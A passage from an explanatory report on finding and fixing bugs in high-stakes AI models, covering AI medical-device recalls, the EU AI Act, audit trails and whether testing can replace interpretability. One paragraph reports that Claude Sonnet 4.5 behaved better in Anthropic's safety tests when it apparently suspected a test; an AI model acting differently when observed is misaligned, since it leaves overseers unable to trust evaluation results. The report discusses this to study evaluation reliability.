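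Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 903 devices. Makers had recalled 7.8% of those without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. After allowing for other differences, the estimated risk of a recall within a year for a typical device was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the margins of error overlapped widely. Recall rates differed more by type of device, at 12.1% for devices that combined software and hardware and 2.1% for standalone software.

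Many recalls of AI-enabled medical devices probably had nothing to do with what a model had learned. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* attributes 75% of 113 recalls to software problems, but its examples include lost scans and scans sent to several patients. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) attributes 68 of 162 recalls to "software design", a category that does not separate ordinary code from learned weights. It attributes only seven to software changes, though another 37 were still under investigation.

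A recall also requires someone to notice the fault. A broken scanner is obvious, but a model that misses a disease slightly more often in one group may never prompt a recall. Low recall rates for standalone software are therefore weak evidence that its models have few bugs.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The main duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Others fall on the deployer, such as a bank that uses it.

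These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). They will now apply to standalone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring, from 2 December 2027. They will apply to high-risk AI built into products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*.

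The Act will require the following:

- **Logging.** The system must record relevant events automatically throughout its life. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months.
- **Monitoring after sale.** The provider must collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use, and report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days.
- **Corrective action.** A provider with reason to think that a system breaks the Act's requirements must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities.
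- **Explanation.** People can ask a deployer to explain a decision that significantly harms them, if it was based on a standalone high-risk system. The deployer must describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

Europeans already have a related right under data-protection law. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that giving the customer a complex formula would not adequately explain the decision, but that showing how different personal data would have changed the result might. The second method in the loan example gives a similar kind of explanation.

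A "substantial modification" is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. It requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. Changes that the provider defined in advance are exempt, much as they are under an FDA plan. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the advance description must be. Providers of credit-scoring systems carry out the assessment themselves, so a new one does not necessarily mean waiting for an outside body.

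### What an audit trail must contain

| Rules | Main demand | Outside approval before a fix? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | Reasons for a decision | No | In force |
| US bank guidance | Evidence of performance | No | Current but unenforceable |
| FDA device rules | Evidence of performance and a record of changes | Often, unless a plan covers the fix | In force; plans are optional |
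| EU AI Act | All three | For some systems, if the change is substantial | High-risk duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 |

A record of changes is most useful for finding a regression, because it narrows the search to what changed, but it does not help with a bug that was there from the start, like the pneumonia model's. A performance test can miss a bug if it measures the wrong outcome. The care-programme score, for example, would have passed a test of how well it predicted cost.

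To be useful for all these bugs, an audit trail must contain, for each decision:

- the inputs as the model received them, after any processing;
- the exact version of the model, including its saved weights;
- the output, the cut-off and any rule that overrode the result;
- what the person in charge saw and decided;
- the reasons given, with the method and reference group used to calculate them;
- what happened afterwards, where anyone can find out.

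For each version, the company also needs the training data, the test results for each slice, the reason for the change and the name of whoever approved it. None of the four sets of rules requires all of this for every model.

American lenders must generally keep records of consumer applications for 25 months. Device makers must keep theirs for the device's expected life or two years, whichever is longer. The EU's six-month minimum for logs may be too short to find a fault in a credit model, because many borrowers take longer than that to default.

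### Whether these duties delay urgent fixes

Suppose a device misses one serious case a week in one group of patients, and a new clearance takes five months. Even if engineers have a working fix on the first day, the device will miss about 20 more cases before the fix is cleared. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, warns that without well-designed change plans, regulation could keep improvements from patients.

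A device maker can often reduce the harm before releasing a corrected model by warning hospitals or asking them not to use the device for the affected patients. Review can also catch mistakes in a hurried repair. Anthropic exposed a second fault in Claude when it removed a workaround it thought it no longer needed. American carmakers can update software without prior approval. Waymo's software fix reached every car within weeks, but did not stop them all from passing school buses illegally.

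A change plan reduces the delay only for repairs that the maker can describe in advance. Even before finding a specific bug, the maker can plan to retrain on more data from any group for which the model performs poorly, and can set the test that the new version must pass. That would cover many bugs caused by too few examples. A new prediction target, like the one that corrected the care-programme score, would be much harder to include.

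The size of the delay is unknown. Lee and colleagues found that 108 of the 182 recalls were still unresolved when their study ended, including 20 that had been open for more than three years. They did not report whether engineering, regulatory review or paperwork was responsible. They suggest time-limited clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data. Using these clearances for urgent fixes could get a correction to patients sooner while still requiring the maker to show that it worked.

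## Whether testing can take the place of interpretability

The FDA mainly asks device makers to show that a model works, and they can often do so without explaining how it works. Some researchers and doctors think showing that it works is enough for any high-stakes model. Others think tests will always miss some dangerous faults, and hospitals should prefer models people can understand.

The two sides debated the question in December 2017 at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. The speakers included Yann LeCun, Patrice Simard and Rich Caruana (NeurIPS, *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana*, 2017). LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, argued that models needed thorough testing, not interpretability. Caruana replied that people may find faults in the testing only if they can interpret the model, and gave the asthma pattern as an example.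 The organisers leaned towards Caruana's view. In their description of the event, NeurIPS's *Interpretable Machine Learning*, they warned that opaque models would not be enough to make self-driving cars safe, because engineers need to understand "their rare but costly mistakes".

### The argument for testing

The case for relying on tests has three premises:

1. People affected by a model care how often it errs in use and how much harm the errors do.
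2. Testing can measure that.
3. Explanations of how the model works add no further assurance, and they can mislead.

If all three are true, a hospital that has tested a model thoroughly gains nothing by also understanding it, so the hospital should never accept a less accurate model for the sake of interpretability.

LeCun still held this view six years after the debate. Cassan quotes him in *AI in Healthcare* as saying that "testing and clinical trials is really where the answer is". LeCun said that passengers trust a taxi driver's brain without an explanation of how it works, and that the reasons people give for their decisions are "mostly rationalizations". The cardiologist Eric Topol, who spoke at the same event, also put accuracy first, but complained that many FDA-cleared AI devices lacked solid evidence.

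Members of the public may agree that accuracy matters most. *Data over dialogue* (2025) cites a citizens' jury whose members were less likely to value interpretability over accuracy in health care than in other fields. It also cites the philosopher Alex John London, who concludes that medicine should favour accuracy whenever the two conflict. Suppose an opaque model misses 10 of every 1,000 cancers and a readable one misses 12. Over 100,000 cancers, the readable model misses 200 more. Choosing it makes sense only if the opaque model might have a hidden fault that would do more harm than those extra misses.

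Several authors defend the premise about explanations. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to improve decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous validation instead, on both the developers' own data and data from elsewhere. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi's research also suggests that people trust a model more when it comes with explanations, even if the model is less accurate. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* points out that a law requiring explanations of opaque models would at present require post hoc explanations, and advises against such a law.

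*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) raises a more basic objection to explanations. Suppose one program classifies moles and a second program explains its answers by their size, shape and colour. A doctor who relies on the explanation needs a reason to believe that it describes the first program correctly. But the doctor cannot follow the workings of the second program either, so the explanation is as hard to verify as the original answer.

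Durán and Jongsma think a doctor can trust an opaque classifier if there is good evidence that it is reliable. By the same standard, a doctor could trust an opaque explanation program if researchers had tested it on models with known faults, so this objection is weaker than it seems. Researchers can find out by experiment whether explanations mislead. In the blind audits, this depended on the tool and the fault.

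### Reliability without an explanation

Durán and Jongsma call their own view computational reliabilism. It holds that doctors are justified in believing a model's result if the model produces trustworthy results most of the time. They list four kinds of evidence for this:

- checks against known solutions and experimental data;
- tests of whether a result depends on some artificial feature of the model;
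- a record of successful and unsuccessful use;
- the judgement of experts.

This list covers much more than a single test score. Durán and Jongsma suggest adding transparency to it, so they don't think that testing makes transparency worthless. They also separate believing a result from acting on it, since a model's reliability does not settle what to do. If a reliable model predicts that a premature baby will develop a dangerous infection, doctors may still disagree about whether to give antibiotics immediately or wait for symptoms because of the side effects.

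This view is weak on critical edge cases because it accepts a model that is right most of the time. Such a model could be right 99.9% of the time and still be wrong about every transferred patient.

### Critics who also distrust explanations

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, agrees with Ghassemi and colleagues that explanations of opaque models can do harm. Ghassemi and colleagues would respond by testing the opaque model more rigorously, whereas Rudin would replace it with an interpretable one. The premise that explanations add no assurance may therefore not apply to models that people can read directly, even if it is true of post hoc explanations.

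Caruana and Rudin differ on how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model. Caruana, in *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models*, says that the most accurate models are usually hard to understand, and that this limits how accurate a model hospitals can safely use. Rudin argues that interpretable models could replace opaque ones in some medical, criminal-justice and image-recognition tasks. On the pneumonia records, Caruana's own readable model was at least as accurate as two opaque ones, but this isn't guaranteed on other tasks. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, also questions whether a simple kind of model is automatically interpretable. A formula with thousands of terms may be as hard to follow as a neural network.

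*Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) sides with Rudin and argues that interpretability makes models easier to audit and debug. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025), Cinà, Röber and colleagues argue that hospitals don't have to choose between testing a model and explaining it. They think developers should always evaluate a model thoroughly and then decide separately how much explanation its use requires. Software that speeds up the reconstruction of scans may need none, while a doctor may need to see why a model predicts complications for a patient.

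Some interpretability researchers now expect less from their field than they once did. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out" (*Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*). He also saw no realistic way to understand a model well enough to provide the "robust guarantees" that some people want. He argued for combining several methods that each add some confidence.

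Nanda's team has since moved towards tasks on current models where researchers can test whether a method helps, as he describes in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that people have to interpret the outputs of earlier tools. Both teams still think that looking inside models is useful.

### How many clean tests it takes

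The premise that testing can measure the error rate depends on how rare the error is. Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of cases, and engineers test it on n cases that they choose independently and at random. The chance that it gets every case right is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A model that fails often is unlikely to pass such a test. Engineers can therefore calculate the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

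(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. This means that a model with a higher rate would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such tests, not that there is a 95% chance that the true rate is lower.

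| What engineers want to show | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 wrong decision in 100 | 300 decisions |
| Fewer than 1 wrong decision in 10,000 | 30,000 decisions |
| Fewer than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| Fewer than 1 catastrophic failure per billion flight hours | 3 billion hours |

A single failure in n test decisions raises the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so engineers would need about 47,000 decisions to show a rate below 1 in 10,000.

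The driving example comes from a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, which used the 2013 death rate for human drivers in the United States. They calculated that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, argued that testing could not establish the much lower failure rates required of flight software. Three billion hours of testing would take about 342,000 years with one aircraft, or 342 years with a thousand.

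Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion that year by asking what a clean record predicts. If engineers start out thinking that every failure rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely, then after n clean trials the chance that the next n are also clean is

(n + 1)/(2n + 1) ≈ 1/2

So after 30,000 correct decisions, there is only an even chance that the next 30,000 will all be correct. To be 99% sure that they will be, the engineers would first need about three million correct decisions in testing.

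These numbers do not depend on how many different inputs are possible. A random sample can measure how often a model fails on the inputs it actually receives, in the same way that an opinion poll works without asking everyone. Bau (2017) overlooks this in *In Code We Trust?*, a reply to the 2017 conference, when he points out that an input of only 1,000 bits has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible values, far more than anyone could test. His stronger argument is that a sample describes future cases only if the world stays the same, and people keep changing it.

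### When thousands of tests count as ten

The rule of three also requires independent trials. Suppose engineers test an X-ray model on 30,000 images, 3,000 from each of ten hospitals, and find no failures. If a fault depends on the scanner, all the images from one hospital may pass or fail together. In that case, the engineers have run ten independent trials rather than 30,000. With n = 10, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 26%, so the model might still fail at a quarter of other hospitals.

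Most faults are less extreme than this. Statisticians often estimate the number of independent cases that a clustered sample is worth as

N/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where N is the total number of cases, m is the number from each hospital and ρ measures how much errors at the same hospital go together. If ρ is only 0.01, the 30,000 images are worth about 970 independent ones. The upper bound is then about 0.3% instead of 0.01%.

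Durán and Jongsma note that IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, differed in reliability between a hospital in New York and one in Copenhagen. Testing at only one of the hospitals could not have revealed this difference, however large the test.

Extra test cases don't help if the test measures the wrong thing. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) discusses a network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to pick out criminals by their faces. It had an AUC of 0.954 on about 1,850 identity photographs. To check that it had not memorised the pictures, Wu and Zhang retrained it with random labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%. Durán argues that none of this justifies calling someone a criminal because of their face. More photographs would make the score more precise but would not provide that justification.

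Durán uses the case to argue that looking inside the network would not help either, since it would only show how the network produced its score. But he concedes that supporters of explanations could disagree. They might show that the network ignored everything relevant to crime, which would be a reason to reject the network.

Language models can also behave differently when tested. In an example from Nanda's talk, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often wrote during Anthropic's safety tests that it seemed to be in a test. Anthropic's researchers used interpretability to check how far they could trust these tests. They weakened the internal activity associated with the model's suspicion, and in some tests it then misbehaved more often. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, good results are little evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

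### Evidence about an earlier version

Test results apply to the version that engineers tested. In late 2025 Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so 275 million miles would have taken them more than two and a half years. Waymo updates its software much more often than that. As the school-bus fault showed, one update can introduce an error that earlier driving could not have revealed.

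Engineers can still use an old version's test results if they measure how often the new version's output differs. Suppose the old version passed 30,000 independent trials, and the two versions then give the same output on another 30,000 random inputs. The old version's failure rate and the rate at which the outputs differ are each probably below 1 in 10,000. The new version can fail only where the old one failed or where their outputs differ, so if both bounds hold, its failure rate is below 2 in 10,000. Each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the confidence that both hold is at least 90%.

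Checking for agreement is easy because nobody has to know the correct answers. It works less well for a self-driving car, because a different decision changes what happens next, so the rest of the recording no longer applies.

To show that a fix worked, engineers have to compare failure rates before and after it. If a fix halves the rate from 1 in 1,000 encounters to 1 in 2,000, they need about 47,000 encounters with each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would expect about 47 failures with the old version and 24 with the new one. They also need to count both encounters and failures, detect failures equally well in both periods, and compare similar situations. Running both versions at the same time and assigning encounters to them at random avoids most of these problems. Running both on the same recorded cases requires far fewer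 cases, because only the cases where the versions differ affect the comparison.

A larger improvement is easier to detect. In Austin, Waymo's four illegal passes in about four school weeks can be compared with the 20 or so school weeks after March, for which it reported no citations. If the risk had been the same in every week, the chance that all four passes would fall in the first four of those 24 weeks is

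(4/24)⁴ = 1/1,296

This is strong evidence of an improvement, but weaker than the number makes it look. The comparison leaves out the weeks between mid-January and March, and it starts the second period just after the last citation, which favors the cars. It also assumes the cars met stopped buses equally often in both periods. Even if we ignore these problems, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/20 passes a week for the later period, or about one every seven school weeks.

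### How supporters of testing can reply

Engineers can test a model on rare cases without waiting for them to turn up in a random sample. If transferred patients account for 1 in 1,000 decisions, a random sample would need 30 million decisions to include 30,000 about transferred patients. But a hospital can test the model on only the records of transferred patients. It can then estimate the overall error rate by multiplying each group's error rate by that group's share of all patients and adding the results. This works well for groups that someone has thought to define.

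Engineers can also simulate rare situations thousands of times. A failure in simulation is often worth investigating, but a run without failures bounds the failure rate only in the simulated world. For example, if Waymo had simulated its driving software without the remote workers, it could not have found the risk that a worker would wrongly answer "No".

Randomised trials avoid the main problem with the pneumonia records, because they show what happens to patients when doctors follow the model's advice. But they are usually too small to rule out rare harm. The pneumonia trial that Cooper and colleagues mention had 1,743 patients. If 5% had asthma and half of those were in the group whose doctors saw the model's advice, that group would include about 44 patients with asthma. Even if none of them died, the upper bound on their risk of death would be nearly 7%.

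Cinà and colleagues add that trials are slow and expensive, and that trial patients often differ from those in ordinary practice. They suggest using explanations to discard medically implausible models before a trial starts. That would save effort, but it could also discard a good model whose reasoning merely looks strange.

Monitoring after release provides far more cases than any trial. By the rule of three, a fault that affects 1 in 10,000 decisions has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 30,000 decisions, which a widely used model might make in a day. But the errors that monitoring finds have already affected patients, and staff have to recognise them as errors. The care-programme score predicted cost accurately, so nobody noticed from those predictions that anything was wrong.

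Engineers may also have evidence from before the test. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that a model has a particular fault, which would affect 1 in 10,000 cases. By Bayes' rule, that chance falls to 3.9% after 10,000 clean trials and to about 0.6% after 30,000. If they had started at 1%, it would have fallen to about 0.05% after the same 30,000 trials. Good prior evidence can therefore replace a lot of testing, but the engineers need a sound reason for starting at 1%, such as a long record with similar models or an understanding of how this one works.

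### Drugs and taxi drivers

Supporters of testing often compare AI models with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. A convincing explanation of why a treatment should work is no substitute for testing it, and doctors have harmed patients by trusting such explanations. For much of the twentieth century, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the chest muscles beneath it, because of a plausible theory about how cancer spreads. Trials later showed that less drastic surgery worked as well.

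However, a drug stays the same after its trial, while a model's makers may change it every few weeks. Doctors also know a lot about how drugs can harm people, so they can check the liver, for example. People have less experience of how learned models fail. Cinà and colleagues also point out that medicine does not treat all its tools like drugs. For example, only specialists may operate X-ray machines, because safe use requires some knowledge of how the machines work and fail.

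LeCun's taxi driver is a better comparison for testing, since a driving test takes less than an hour and nobody examines the driver's brain. But the examiner already has strong evidence that people who can stop for a red light and know what a school bus is will almost certainly understand why they should stop for a school bus. A network that passes the same test may have learned something quite different. Drivers also differ more in their faults, so one driver's blind spot affects only one taxi, while a software fault can affect the whole fleet.

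### Whether interpretability gives a bound on failure

If testing has to show how rare a failure is, interpretability should have to as well, but it usually can't. A person who reads a scorecard can see how it reaches every decision, but needs outcomes to know how many are wrong. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* treats accurate prediction, faithful explanation and benefit to patients as separate properties, and warns against using evidence of one in place of testing the others.

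Mathematical guarantees for explanation methods do not solve this problem. *Explainable AI works but only when we don't need it* (2023) argues that the useful guarantees apply to simple cases, where people hardly need an explanation, and not to large networks with many inputs. Formal proof can set bounds on a network's behavior, but so far mainly for small networks with precise specifications.

Inspection can still provide measurable evidence. Suppose investigators find half of all planted faults of a certain kind, and then find nothing in a new model. If the chance of such a fault was 10% before the inspection, it is now about 5.3%. For a fault that affects 1 in 10,000 cases, about 7,000 random trials without a failure would provide equally strong evidence.

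For a fault that affects one case in a million, engineers would need about 700,000 clean trials to match the same inspection. The best statistical argument for interpretability is that random testing becomes less useful as a fault becomes rarer, while a rule that applies to very few patients may be just as visible in a readable model as one that applies to many.

The argument depends on how often investigators find natural faults, which nobody knows and which may be far less often than they find planted ones. A rare fault may also leave a fainter trace in a network, because it had less influence on training. Investigators also do not have to look inside the model. In several blind audits, they did better with well-chosen prompts than with tools that read activations.

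The type of data also affects whether a doctor can judge a model's explanation. Cinà and colleagues point out that a doctor can judge one that names a patient's blood sugar, because the feature has a clear meaning. But if a map highlights a kidney on a scan, the doctor cannot tell whether the model has recognised a kidney or something else in the same place.

### Four different jobs

Engineers who deal with critical bugs have at least four tasks, and the argument that testing can replace interpretability fails at a different point for each. Much of the disagreement comes from treating testing and interpretability as competing ways to do a single task.

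| Job | Premise that fails |
|---|---|
| Estimating a failure rate | None for common errors; "testing can measure that" for very rare ones |
| Discovering an unknown bug | "Testing can measure that" |
| Locating a cause | "People care how often it errs", because engineers need to know more than that |
| Verifying a fix | "Explanations add no further assurance", if the model is readable or a proof is possible |

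LeCun and Ghassemi and colleagues are right about estimating how often a model fails, because only outcomes can establish the failure rate. An explanation that makes doctors more confident without establishing that rate may do harm. For very rare failures, neither testing nor interpretability can give a trustworthy rate, except where a proof is possible. Without a proof, engineers should report an upper bound, such as 3/n after n cases with no failures, and the conditions under which they collected those cases.

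To discover an unknown bug, a test must include the right cases and count the right thing as an error. The pneumonia team's test did neither for asthma patients treated at home, and a readable rule exposed the problem. But interpretability does not always help, since the formula behind the care-programme score could have looked sensible to any reader. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity is a problem when it makes it harder to ensure a model works in new places or to combine its judgement with a doctor's. Because each method of looking for faults misses different ones, there is reason to use more than one.

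An engineer who knows that a model fails on 30% of transferred patients still has to decide what to change, even if patients care only about the failure rate. Engineers can sometimes find the cause without looking inside the model. DeGrave and colleagues confirmed one shortcut by swapping markers on X-rays, and OpenAI traced the goblins by counting words and comparing rewards. In both cases, researchers changed or compared a suspected cause and checked the effect. Reading a model's internals is most useful when nobody suspects a particular cause yet, or when an experiment on the inputs cannot distinguish between two possible causes.

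Testing can verify a fix if engineers can collect enough new cases like the ones that failed. They can do that for transferred patients, but it is much harder to collect cases in which a self-driving car meets a stopped bus, asks a remote worker and gets the wrong answer. In a readable model, an engineer can see whose scores an edit changes without running the model on those patients, but still needs their outcomes to check whether the new scores are right.
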